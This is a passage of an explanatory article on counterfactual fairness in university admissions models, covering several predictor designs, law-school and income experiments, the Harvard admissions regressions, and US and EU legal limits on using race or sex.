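The correction is tiny here because men's advantage on the test is only 2 points. The table shows what would happen if the advantage were 20 points and the committee's rule stayed the same.

| Applicant with a score of 65 | Averaged predictor | Adjusted-score predictor, 2-point advantage | Adjusted-score predictor, 20-point advantage |
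|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 68.0% | 68.4% | 72% |
| Man | 68.0% | 67.6% | 64% |

Over the whole simulated pool, the average prediction is 61.3% for both women and men, so the last percentage point of the gap disappears. The expected number of admissions stays at 3,063 out of 5,000. Wang and colleagues prove that the adjustment never changes this total, which matters to a university with a fixed number of places.

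They also prove that no counterfactually fair predictor changes the averaged predictor's results less. But the proof compares only the overall share of applicants admitted, so a lottery that gave every applicant a 61.3% chance of admission would pass the same test.

### Why a university cannot meet both standards

The adjusted-score predictor violates counterfactual equal opportunity. Applicants A and B both scored 85, but A's chance is now 76.0% and B's is 75.3%. Changing the sex on A's form but not her score would lower her chance.

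No better formula can avoid this. A rule that meets counterfactual equal opportunity ignores sex, so it gives everyone with score a the same chance d(a). Counterfactual fairness then requires d(65) = d(67), because C, a woman who scored 65, would have scored 67 as a man. A woman with 67 would have scored 69 as a man, so d(67) = d(69), and so on up the scale. If a higher score never lowers an applicant's chance, the rule must give everyone the same chance.

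Wang and colleagues say that no decision can meet both standards, but a lottery does, and so does a rule that uses only qualifications that sex doesn't affect, such as age. For any other rule, the university has to decide whether C's chance of admission should reflect her actual score or allow for the score she would have had.

### Predicting first-year grades at law school

Kusner and colleagues tried their standard on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They predicted each student's average first-year grade from the student's earlier grades and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance test. They believed that race and sex had affected all three measures, so a counterfactually fair model could not use the earlier grades or the LSAT directly.

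They built two causal models to get around this. One assumes that students' grades and LSAT scores depend on race, sex and a hidden level of knowledge that is unrelated to either. The researchers estimated each student's knowledge and predicted first-year grades from it alone. The other treats earlier grades and LSAT scores as the sum of an effect of race, an effect of sex and a remainder. The researchers estimated the two effects by regression and predicted first-year grades from the remainders.

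The table gives the root-mean-square error, a measure of how far predictions typically fall from the students' actual grades.

| Inputs to the prediction | Error |
|---|---|
| Earlier grades, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Earlier grades and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Remainders after removing the effects of race and sex | 0.918 |
| Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The counterfactually fair models have errors 5% and 6% larger than the full model's. Some increase is unavoidable if race affects first-year grades too, because a model that ignores this effect predicts the recorded grades less well. None of the models predicts grades accurately.

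Kusner and colleagues tested fairness by using the knowledge model to simulate the same students with a different race or sex. Changing race changed the full model's predictions, but changing sex had little effect, because the estimated effect of sex on earlier grades and LSAT scores was very small. The model without race and sex behaved similarly but came closer to the standard. The researchers acknowledge that these results hold only if the knowledge model is true.

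### Predicting income

Wang and colleagues used the Adult income data to compare the adjusted-score predictor with Kusner and colleagues' method of predicting from the remainders. One gap is the average change in the prediction when only a person's group changes, and the other is the average change when their other attributes change with it.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap when other attributes change | Gap when other attributes stay fixed |
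|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | 78.6% | 16.2 points | 2.5 points |
| Averaged predictor | 77.4% | 14.1 points | 0 |
| Adjusted-score predictor | 77.1% | 0 | −9.1 points |
| Kusner and colleagues' method | 75.1% | 0 | −14.8 points |

The negative figures mean that the corrected models favour the disadvantaged group among people with the same recorded attributes. This is the same conflict between the two standards as in the admissions simulation, but much larger.

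The adjusted-score predictor is about one percentage point more accurate than predicting a low income for everyone, and Kusner and colleagues' method is slightly less accurate.

Wang and colleagues say their predictor leads by two points because it uses all the available attributes, while the other method uses only the remainders. This explanation is doubtful. Each recomputed attribute is a group average plus the applicant's remainder, so both methods use the same information about an applicant. With ordinary linear regression, they would give identical predictions. The lead must come from how the researchers fitted the two models, and it may not appear on other data.

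### Is this just demographic parity?

Demographic parity requires the predictions to have the same distribution in every group. For yes-or-no decisions, this means equal admission rates. A university can check this by counting, without a causal model, but many researchers consider the criterion crude because it doesn't depend on which members of each group are admitted. For example, a university could satisfy it by admitting the best-qualified men and the same proportion of women chosen at random.

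In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued that counterfactual fairness adds very little to demographic parity. In the first half of their argument, they assume that applicants' background factors are unrelated to their group. Under counterfactual fairness, changing an applicant's group never changes their prediction. The prediction therefore depends only on background factors, so its distribution is the same in every group, as demographic parity requires.

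The second half argues the converse. For any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, we can define the applicant's background factor as the predictor's output. This factor is unrelated to group membership because the predictions have the same distribution in every group. A model that outputs this factor is therefore counterfactually fair.

Rosenblatt and Witter also repeated the law school study with two simple methods that need no causal model. Both find the percentile of a student's predicted grade among students of the same race and sex, then assign the grade at that percentile among all students. Their errors were 0.919 and 0.921, compared with 0.936 for the knowledge model, 0.908 for the remainders and 0.881 for the full model.

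Predictions based on the remainders were the most accurate of the corrected predictions, but they clearly failed demographic parity, which they would have passed if the causal model behind them had been right. A university can use the same check on its own corrections. If the average adjusted prediction still differs between men and women, something in the causal model is wrong, though a wrong model can also pass the check.

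Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, accepts that the first half of the argument holds for simple causal models but rejects the second half. Silva was one of the four researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness. A background factor in a causal model is supposed to be something real that helped produce the applicant's score, and calling a model's output a background factor doesn't make it one.

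Silva's counterexample is easy to adapt to admissions. Suppose women's scores average 50 and men's average 52, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. A model rates applicants by how far their scores are above or below their own group's average, so it satisfies demographic parity. A woman with 70 is one standard deviation above average, so she gets the same rating as a man with 72.

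This is counterfactually fair only if she would have scored 72 as a man. That would be true if sex moved every score by 2 points. But growing up as men might have changed the women's schooling in ways that helped some of them and hurt others. If the correlation between applicants' scores as women and as men were 0.5, she would have scored 62 on average as a man, only half a standard deviation above the men's mean. The admissions files would look the same in either case, because no applicant takes the test as both a woman and a man.

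Rosenblatt and Witter partly anticipated this. They wrote that they were given only a predictor and could build a causal model of their choice. Their theorem is therefore true but weak, because a university can't choose how sex affects its applicants. Their practical point is stronger. When researchers assume, as Wang and colleagues do, that a group difference moves everyone's score by the same amount, ranking applicants within their own group gives the same order as the causal correction.

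A looser assumption is that applicants would keep their rank, so that a woman who did better than 80% of women would have done better than 80% of men had she been a man. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this assumption for sequences of decisions in health care. The assumption also rules out the case where some people gain and others lose.

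### When the group is linked to something it did not cause

The first half of Rosenblatt and Witter's argument can also fail. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied programs that judge whether a person in a photograph has blond hair. They used an image generator to change the sex-related features of faces, such as beards and jawlines, and had five people reject the poor results. This left 230 pairs of photographs that were meant to differ only in the person's apparent sex.

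An ordinary program gave different answers for the two photographs in 10.3% of pairs. Training it to give the same answer for both reduced this to 2.5%, but the largest difference between men's and women's error rates grew from 47 to 51 percentage points. In a second experiment, on recognising smiles, inconsistent pairs fell from 18.1% to 9.2% of the total, while the difference in error rates grew from 7.7 to 8.7 points.

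Jung and colleagues blame attributes such as hair length, which are correlated with beards and jawlines but not caused by them. Changing the apparent sex in a photograph doesn't change hair length, so a program can rely on hair length and still pass the counterfactual test. They measured group fairness by equalized odds, so the experiment doesn't test demographic parity directly, but the same mechanism would let a program pass the counterfactual test while violating demographic parity.

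Something similar could happen in admissions. Suppose women from poor families are less likely to apply than men from poor families. Women who apply would then be richer on average than men who apply, even though gender has no effect on family wealth. A model that rewarded family wealth could be counterfactually fair and still admit more women than men.

### Comparing applicants of equal ability

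Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, connect the two standards differently. They assume that the university can estimate each applicant's underlying ability, and that luck also affects the record, for instance when a noisy neighbour disturbs someone's homework. In their counterfactual, the applicant's ability stays the same but the luck is drawn again at random. Under these assumptions, counterfactual fairness is the same as demographic parity among people of equal ability.

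One method corrects the predictions of a model that a university has already fitted. It ranks an applicant's prediction among those for applicants of the same sex and similar ability, then finds the predictions at that rank among women and among men of that ability. The corrected prediction is the average of the two, weighted by each sex's share of applicants.

In practice the university has to sort applicants into bands of similar ability. The bands must be narrow enough that the people in each are comparable, but wide enough to contain enough people. With the best choice of bands, the upper bound on the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of applicants, so halving it takes about eight times as many applicants. Generali Lince and colleagues prove that no method can estimate the ideal fair predictions at a faster rate.

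The method was tested on the law school data, for Black and white students. The figures are relative to an uncorrected model, so an unfairness of 0.009 means 0.9% of the original unfairness remains.

| Method | Error | Unfairness among students of equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting from estimated knowledge alone | 1.086 | 0.0015 |
| Demographic parity, ignoring ability | 1.052 | 0.088 |
| New method | 1.054 | 0.009 |

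The new method leaves about a tenth of the unfairness and is almost as accurate as the method that ignores ability. But these figures depend on estimating ability with Kusner and colleagues' causal model. When the researchers used a neural network instead, the new method left 20% of the unfairness, and demographic parity made the unfairness more than sixteen times worse. A university that can't measure ability well therefore can't tell how fair its corrected predictions are.

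The method also allows partial corrections. Averaging the original and corrected predictions leaves a quarter of the unfairness, because the measure is based on squared distances.

### Correcting some effects and leaving others

Counterfactual fairness removes every effect of the sensitive attribute, including effects that a university might consider legitimate. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley faced claims of bias because it rejected women more often than men, but women had tended to apply for more competitive courses.

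Suppose a university has two departments, one that admits 60% of its applicants and one that admits 20%, both without regard to sex. If 80% of men apply to the first and 80% of women to the second, and the remaining 20% of each apply to the other department, the university admits 52% of men and 28% of women. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern appears in the totals but not in any of the parts.

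*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, if nothing outside the causal model influences both sex and the choice of department, counterfactual fairness requires equal overall admission rates at Berkeley. The two departments in the example would fail this requirement, although neither discriminates. Kusner and colleagues judge the difference in admission rates acceptable if applicants controlled their choice of course. Someone who thinks schools steered girls away from the less competitive courses would disagree.

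Path-specific fairness lets a university make this distinction. The university draws the causal graph, marks which chains of arrows from the sensitive attribute S to the decision are unfair, and changes the attribute along those chains only. Marking only the direct arrow from S to the decision gives counterfactual equal opportunity, while marking every chain gives counterfactual fairness.

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) describes an admissions example in which race affects applicants' educational opportunities, which affect both their preparation for college and their skill at taking the admissions test. A university might accept score differences that reflect preparation but want to correct those that reflect access to test coaching.

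Suppose poorer opportunities lower women's scores by 10 points, 6 through weaker preparation and 4 through less coaching. Applicant C, who scored 65, would then have scored 75 if she were a man. If the university corrects only for coaching, it treats her score as 69. Under the simulated committee's rule, the adjusted-score predictor gives her a 70.0% chance of admission with the full correction and 68.8% with the partial one, compared with 68.0% for the averaged predictor.

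Silva describes the calculation as conceptually simple but would "never say that implementing it is easy". The university would have to know how many of the 10 points came from coaching, which it can't work out from test scores alone.

### When fairness means a lottery

Nilforoshan and colleagues also simulated 100,000 applicants to see what happens to a college that follows these standards. The applicants came from two racial groups, one of which had fewer educational opportunities and therefore weaker preparation and lower scores. The college wanted to admit students who would graduate, and to admit more applicants from the disadvantaged group. For each causal standard, the researchers calculated the admissions policy that best served these goals while satisfying the standard.

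In every case, another policy with the same number of places would have produced more graduates and admitted more disadvantaged students. The researchers proved, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues did, that this is almost always true. Anyone who cares about graduation, and is neutral or positive about diversity, would therefore prefer the other policy, although the original policy does not necessarily leave every group of applicants worse off.

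Counterfactual fairness gave the most extreme result, since the best policy that satisfied it admitted everyone with the same probability, whatever their score. The same was true of the path-specific version that corrected only for the effect of opportunities on test-taking.

To see why, take the applicant with the highest chance of admission, p. Had this person belonged to the other group, they might have had any score, with some scores more likely than others. Counterfactual fairness requires their average chance of admission across those possible scores to equal p. Since no chance is higher than p, everyone in the other group must have a chance of exactly p. The same reasoning in reverse shows that everyone in the first group must also have a chance of p.

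This argument doesn't apply to applicant C, because we know from the simulation exactly what she would have scored as a man. If sex changes every score by exactly 2 points, a cut-off of 60 for women and 62 for men is counterfactually fair. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such constant effects unusual, and race or sex probably affects some applicants much more than others. A university that uses the adjusted-score predictor therefore avoids the lottery by assuming it knows what each applicant would have scored more precisely than it does. It could also accept approximate fairness, as Generali Lince and colleagues allow.

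Silva does not mention this result but answers the general objection. Silva treats counterfactual fairness as a way to choose which information a prediction may use, and says that anyone who expects it to determine how places are allocated has "seriously misunderstood it". Silva argues that the college should predict something like first-year grades in a counterfactually fair way, then use a separate rule to make offers. That rule could require a minimum number of students from some background.

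This division of labour is reasonable, but accepting it means accepting much of the criticism, because Nilforoshan and colleagues were writing about offers, and under this division offers need not be counterfactually fair. It also counts against the adjusted-score predictor, which starts from a committee's admissions and rejections. Silva suggests that if past decisions were biased, perhaps a university should not imitate them at all, even in a corrected form.

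Silva also raises a harder objection. A university can correct for the disadvantage behind an applicant's low score, but that disadvantage may continue after the applicant enrols. Some students admitted this way may then be more likely to fail, and those who do would lose time and money. Silva argues that institutions should share this risk, for example by making it easy for such students to transfer to a programme that better suits their circumstances.

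## What must be known, and permitted, before a correction can be relied on?

The averaged predictor removes whatever the regression attributes to sex. It removes the right amount only if the coefficient for sex measures how differently the committee treated men and women with the same qualifications. *Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions* makes the usual assumption that there are "no open backdoor paths", which rules out unrecorded common causes such as the famous school described earlier. The paper leaves it to the university to propose a sensible causal model, and the university cannot tell from the fitting procedure if its model is a bad one.

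### An interview missing from the files

Suppose a committee interviews every applicant, but the files don't record how the interviews went. Among men with a test score of 70, it admits 80% of those who interview well and 30% of the rest. It admits women with the same score either at these same rates or at rates 10 percentage points lower.

| Who interviews well | Treatment of women | Men admitted | Women admitted | Coefficient for being a man |
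|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of men, 40% of women | Same as men | 60% | 50% | 0.4 |
| 40% of men, 60% of women | 10 points lower | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% of men, 40% of women | 10 points lower | 60% | 40% | 0.8 |

In the first row the committee is fair, but the regression shows a preference for men. In the second row the regression misses a real bias, and in the third it doubles the gap that the bias produces. A good interview adds 50 points to an applicant's chance of admission, so

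gap in admission rates = committee's bias + 50 × (men's share of good interviews − women's share)

The university can calculate only the left side. If it averaged the predictions over sex in the first row, it would give men and women a 55% chance each, correcting for discrimination even though the committee had treated them alike. In the second row, averaging would change nothing, and women would still be penalized.

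A logistic regression can also understate a bias when men and women interview equally well. Suppose half of each group interviews well, men's log-odds of admission are 2 after a good interview and −2 after a bad one, and women's are 1 lower in both cases. The committee then admits 50% of men and 39% of women, a difference of only 0.45 in log-odds rather than 1. The 11-point difference in admission rates is still an accurate average of the committee's bias, which is a good reason to report such effects in percentage points, as the experts did in the lawsuit against Harvard.

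### Two regressions of Harvard's decisions

Students for Fair Admissions (SFFA), the group that won the 2023 Supreme Court case, also accused Harvard of penalising Asian American applicants. Each side hired an economist, Peter Arcidiacono for SFFA and David Card for Harvard. Both fitted logistic regressions to Harvard's decisions on American applicants to the classes of 2014 to 2019. They agreed on many of the columns to use, including test scores, grades, sex, parents' education, type of school, and Harvard's own academic and extracurricular ratings. They disagreed about the following.

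| Choice | Arcidiacono | Card |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard's "personal rating" | Left out | Included |
| Recruited athletes, legacies, children of staff, and applicants on a special interest list | Left out | Included |
| Parents' occupation, intended career, and whether staff interviewed the applicant | Left out | Included |
| Admissions cycles | One model for all six | A model for each |
| Effect of race can differ for disadvantaged applicants | Yes | No |

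The personal rating was the main point of dispute. Admissions officers used it to score qualities such as likeability, courage and kindness, relying heavily on essays and recommendation letters. Like the missing interview, it contains information that the other columns lack. But officers could see an applicant's race when they assigned the rating, so it could also reflect discrimination.

The appeals court's opinion in *Students for Fair Admissions v. President & Fellows of Harvard* (2020) reports the effect of being Asian American, measured as the average change in all applicants' predicted chances of admission when only that identity changes. The effect was −0.08 percentage points when the model included the personal rating, too small to distinguish from zero, and a statistically significant −0.34 points when it did not.

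Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom (2022), in *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions*, estimated a larger penalty of about 1 percentage point. They left out athletes, legacies and other special groups, and about 5% of the remaining Asian American applicants got in. Treating those applicants as white would have raised their admission rate by 19%. Two of the three economists had worked for SFFA on the case, though SFFA did not fund the paper. Adding the personal rating to their model cut the penalty by less than half, so the rating does not explain all of their disagreement with Card.

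The choice of applicants matters because an average over a very selective university's pool hides how much a coefficient affects competitive applicants. A coefficient of −0.3 would lower a 30% chance of admission to 24%, but a 1% chance only to 0.7%. In his rebuttal to Card in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College*, Arcidiacono objected that including uncompetitive applicants obscured the racial penalties. The appeals court used their inclusion against SFFA, reasoning that an average over everyone does not establish that race matters to applicants with a realistic chance, even though a given coefficient changes those applicants' chances more than it changes uncompetitive applicants' chances.

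### Did race influence the personal rating?

The appeals court explained why the regressions alone couldn't settle the case. Leaving the rating out can make a fair university appear to discriminate if race is only correlated with the rating, but including it can hide real discrimination if race influences the rating.

Arcidiacono had substantial evidence that race influenced the personal rating. Among applicants in the top tenth by grades and test scores, 22% of Asian Americans received a strong personal rating, compared with 30% of white, 34% of Hispanic and 47% of African American applicants. Holding the other recorded attributes constant, an average Asian American applicant had a 17.8% chance of a strong rating, and would have had a 21.6% chance without the apparent penalty. Harvard offered no competing regression of the rating. Arcidiacono and his co-authors add that Asian Americans were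 stronger than white applicants on the recorded attributes that usually accompany a high personal rating.

Card argued that the letters and essays already differed when they reached Harvard. Among applicants with the second-highest academic rating, 43% of white applicants had very strong recommendations, compared with 37% of Asian Americans. Teachers at crowded schools may write more perfunctory letters, for example, and some teachers may be biased. The *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics* (2020), from outside economists advising the appeals court, defended Card's inclusion of the rating as methodologically sound.

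The trial judge accepted both kinds of model as reasonable and considered the results with and without the rating. She thought slight unconscious bias was possible, but that letters and real differences between applicants explained most of the gap. She also believed the admissions officers who testified that they had not used race in the rating. She found no intentional discrimination, and the appeals court upheld her decision.

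One of the appeals court's statistical arguments was weak. The court stressed that, when the model left out the personal rating, the penalty was statistically significant in only one of the six years and the estimate was positive in two. But a single year contains about a sixth of the data, so its margin of error is about 2.4 times as wide as that of the six-year estimate. Suppose a constant penalty puts the six-year estimate 2.5 standard errors below zero. We would then expect, on average, about one year with a significant penalty and one with a positive estimate. The yearly results are therefore compatible with a small, steady penalty.

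Arcidiacono and his co-authors also argue that missing qualifications don't explain the penalty. Asian Americans were stronger on most of what Harvard recorded, they reason, so they were probably stronger on what it didn't record, and the true penalty would be larger than the estimate. But strength in one area need not carry over to another, as the recommendation letters illustrate. Arcidiacono and his co-authors also point out that their model fits the decisions unusually well. This makes a large omission less likely, but a penalty of 1 point is small enough for a modest omission to matter.

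In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard because it openly considered race, without deciding which regression was right. A university that wanted to correct a model of its own decisions would have to settle that question. If it kept a biased rating among the qualifications and averaged the model's predictions over race, the bias in the rating would remain. If it dropped a fair rating, it would mistake differences in applicants' letters for its own discrimination and correct for them.

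### Causal models that fit equally well

The adjusted-score predictor also needs the qualifications each applicant would have had in another group, which nobody can observe. *The Fairness Field Guide* notes that this is true of counterfactual outcomes in general. Data about other people helps only if we assume how their results relate to the applicant's.

Suppose half of the women and half of the men in the files passed an advanced mathematics course. The averaged predictor gives applicants who passed a 70% chance of admission and those who failed a 40% chance. One causal model assumes that sex made no difference to anyone's result. Another assumes that everyone would have had the opposite result if they had been the other sex.

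Both models exactly match the data in the university's files. They would even predict the same results for an impossible experiment that assigned people's sex at random at birth. But the adjusted-score predictor leaves the chances at 70% and 40% under the first model and gives everyone a 55% chance under the second.

The difference between the groups' pass rates gives only a range for how many of the women who failed would have passed as men. If 40% of women and 60% of men passed, then 60 of every 100 women failed. At least 20 of those 60 would have passed as men, since the men's pass rate is 20 points higher, but all 60 might have. The number is exactly 20 only if being a man never causes anyone to fail. A larger sample would give more precise pass rates, but it would not show where the number falls between 20 and 60. A university therefore has to defend its assumption with evidence from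 outside the files, such as research on how the course was taught.

### Can sex or race change while the rest of a person stays fixed?

Some critics doubt there is a true answer to find. In *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to causal graphs that draw sex as a separate variable with arrows to its effects. They argue that many of those supposed effects, such as the subjects people study and the way others treat them, are part of what makes sex a social category. An arrow from sex to choice of subject would then be like claiming that being a bachelor causes a man to be unmarried.

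If they are right, we can't change a person's sex and ask which other attributes would change as a result, because those attributes partly define sex. Whether a committee discriminates would then depend on a judgement about which differences between men and women it may fairly take into account. The graph would reflect that judgement but couldn't be used to justify it.

*Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions* replies in a footnote that we can still define hypothetical interventions, such as being born a different sex. It cites Greiner and Rubin's *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), which makes the more limited proposal of studying what happens when a decision-maker perceives a different sex or race. A researcher can alter that perception by changing the name at the top of a file, much as William Evans retyped one application at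 St George's.

This approach also gives a rule for choosing controls. A test score already exists when a reader first learns the applicant's sex, so the reader's perception can't have altered it. Anything the reader produces later may be an effect of that perception. By this rule, Harvard's personal rating should not be a control if officers knew the applicant's race when they assigned it. The letters and essays should be controls because they came earlier, but the experts could not fully code them as variables, so they lacked the data to estimate the effect even with a clear definition of it.

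Interpreting the counterfactual as a change in what a reader perceives works well for counterfactual equal opportunity, which holds qualifications fixed. It works much less well for counterfactual fairness, because to work out what a woman would have scored as a man, the university needs to know the effects of every teacher, parent and coach who treated her as a girl. Changing the name on her application doesn't reveal those effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection also applies to perception, since a reader who sees a different name may also imagine a different background.

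*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2025) raises a practical version of the problem in credit decisions. If we change applicants' race but keep their postcodes, we may describe people who rarely or never exist. The averaged predictor can also make predictions for such people. If the files contain no women from boys' schools, its prediction for such a woman comes entirely from the formula.

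Popoola and Sheppard instead match each person with a real member of the other group who has similar finances and the same recorded outcome. They do not claim that the match shows what would have happened to the first person. If the method were used in admissions with the committee's decision as the outcome, it would never compare a woman whom the committee unfairly rejected with the similar man it admitted.

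### Recording the sensitive attribute

Both corrections need the sex or race of past applicants, and the adjusted-score predictor also needs each new applicant's. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for when these records are incomplete. It notes that privacy law often restricts collection and that people may withhold the information because they fear discrimination. About 8% of applicants in the Harvard data did not report a race, and there is some evidence that these applicants were disproportionately white and Asian American. Arcidiacono and his co-authors treated them as a separate group.

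An organisation can guess the missing attribute from other data, such as a name. According to the survey, a poor guess can make a bias look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose a committee admits 60% of men and 40% of women, and the university guesses sex correctly for 80% of each group, with errors unrelated to admission. If equal numbers of men and women apply, the admission rates are 56% for applicants guessed to be men and 44% for those guessed to be women, so a 20-point gap looks like 12 points.

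The university can also overestimate the gap if the committee reacts to the same clue the university uses to identify the minority. Suppose half of a minority's applicants have a distinctive surname, and the committee admits 20% of those applicants and 40% of everyone else. The minority's overall admission rate is then 30%, which is 10 points below the majority's. If the university counts only people with distinctive surnames as the minority, it will measure a gap of 20 points.

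Even complete records depend on how the university defines the groups. Harvard counted an applicant with one Asian and one white parent as Asian American, and one with any African ancestry as African American. The experts used a single category for Asian Americans, so their coefficient could hide a penalty on one nationality and a bonus for another. Recording the attribute also helps little if the fitting method discards it, as GRADE's did by setting the coefficients to zero.

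### What American law settles about race and sex

*The Goose and the Gander*, a comment in the *Texas Law Review*, explains that the Supreme Court based its 2023 decision on the Equal Protection Clause and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The clause binds public universities, and Title VI binds any university that receives federal money, so few universities are exempt from both. How the decision affects a model depends on whose race the model uses.

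| Method | Past applicants' race | New applicant's race | Position in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted model that includes race | Used | Used | Almost certainly unlawful |
| Adjusted-score predictor for race | Used | Used | Almost certainly unlawful |
| Averaged predictor for race | Used | Not used | Undecided |
| Model trained without race | Not used | Not used | Generally lawful, with disputes over proxies |

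The adjusted-score predictor gives two applicants with identical records different chances because of their race, which is what the Court prohibited. The majority opinion, excerpted on the blog Legal Insurrection, lets universities consider what applicants write about how race affected their own lives. That exception doesn't cover the adjusted-score predictor, because it credits every member of a group with the group's average disadvantage, including members who never experienced it.

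The rules on sex are looser. The 2023 case concerned only race, and under *United States v. Virginia* (1996) a public university may treat men and women differently if it has an "exceedingly persuasive justification". Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education, exempts undergraduate admissions at private universities. An adjustment for sex might therefore be lawful at a private university but not at a public one.

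### Does using race only in training treat applicants unequally?

No American court appears to have decided this question. A university could argue that the averaged predictor applies the same formula to everyone, since two applicants with the same record always get the same score. The university can calculate the average in advance for every possible set of qualifications, so the scoring program needs no column for race.

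A rejected applicant could answer that race still shaped the formula. In the earlier school example, the averaged predictor gave a man from the mostly male type of school a chance 8 points lower than the model without sex did. If the two groups were races instead of sexes, he could say he lost those points because the university used racial data. The university would reply that those points came from its committee's past preference for his group.

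In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employment case, the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because of their racial pattern. A university that chose averaging because it liked the racial make-up of the resulting class might face a similar objection. But New Haven acted after the candidates had taken the exam, whereas a university could choose its formula before anyone applied. Its position would also be stronger if it chose averaging to remove a documented bias rather than to reach a particular number of minority students.

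The 2023 majority warned that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly", which could also be an argument against deleting race. If a university leaves race out of a model trained on decisions from years when it gave minority applicants a preference, proxies may preserve part of that preference, which averaging would remove. A university that wants to remove all of its old racial preference may therefore need racial data in training, although proxies evidently preserved little of the preference in the ranking experiment by Lee, Harvey and colleagues.

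### The Justice Department's findings in 2026

The federal government now actively searches for hidden preferences. On 21 October 2026 the Justice Department announced that Ohio State University's medical school had favoured Black and Hispanic applicants over white and Asian ones. *OSU College of Medicine Discriminated, DOJ Claims* (Alonso, 2026) reports that this was the tenth such finding against a medical or law school in 2026, and that 20 investigations were still open. These are the department's conclusions, not court rulings. Ohio State denies considering race and plans to contest the finding.

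Some of the department's evidence came from admitted students' scores on the MCAT, the medical school entrance test. In 2025 the median was 514 for Black students, 515 for Hispanic students and 517 for Asian students. Such a difference can arise without any racial preference. Suppose a school admits everyone who scores at least 510. If one group's admitted scores are spread evenly from 510 to 518 and another's from 510 to 524, the medians are 514 and 517, even though both groups faced the same cut-off. A racial preference could produce the same medians, so they aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

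The department also objected to "super screeners", who re-read randomly selected applications to keep scoring consistent. Unlike the first readers, they could see applicants' race, and the department inferred from this and the racial disparities that the school had discriminated intentionally. This is a problem for any university that wants to check a model for bias, because someone has to see race to do it. Separating the people who audit the scores from those who choose students would at least make that inference harder to draw.

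A third piece of evidence was a scale of socioeconomic disadvantage developed at the University of California, Davis, medical school. It includes parents' education and whether the applicant comes from an underserved area, and the department calls it a "race proxy". Critics of the investigations reply that the 2023 decision left universities free to consider socioeconomic factors and to hope for a diverse class, as long as they don't use race to select it.

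This dispute affects universities that replace a correction for race with one for family income or access to coaching. Earlier litigation favours them. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to review a ruling that upheld a selective Virginia high school's race-neutral admissions policy, which challengers claimed was meant to reduce the number of Asian American students. But declining to hear a case sets no national precedent, so the question remains open.

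### European rules on admissions systems and sensitive data

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems that determine admission to education at any level as high-risk. A university that builds such a system for its own use must examine the training data for bias, keep technical records and arrange for human oversight, among other duties. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment to postpone them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for admissions systems. The starting date depends on that amendment.

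The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts the use of data on racial or ethnic origin but does not put sex in the same specially protected category. A European university can therefore record applicants' sex more easily than their race. Article 10(5) of the AI Act makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, who may process specially protected data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must limit access to the data, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

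The averaged predictor fits these conditions reasonably well. After fitting the model, the university needs only the coefficients and each group's share of applicants, so it can delete the individual records of race. The adjusted-score predictor would require the race of every new applicant for as long as the university used it. It is unclear whether an exception for correcting bias extends to routine scoring of that kind.

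Permission to process the data would not by itself make the resulting decision lawful. EU equality law lets member states adopt measures to compensate for disadvantages linked to race. In employment cases, however, the EU's Court of Justice has rejected rules that gave women automatic priority, while accepting preferences that left room to consider each candidate's circumstances. A formula that adjusts scores automatically might fail a similar test.

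It is also uncertain whether the AI Act covers a plain logistic regression. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines mention logistic regression among established methods that can fall outside the Act's definition of an AI system. That passage concerns mathematical optimisation, so it may not apply to a model that scores people. If the passage does apply, a university using the simple model would not have to meet the duties for high-risk systems, but would also lose the exception that lets it use racial data to find and correct bias.
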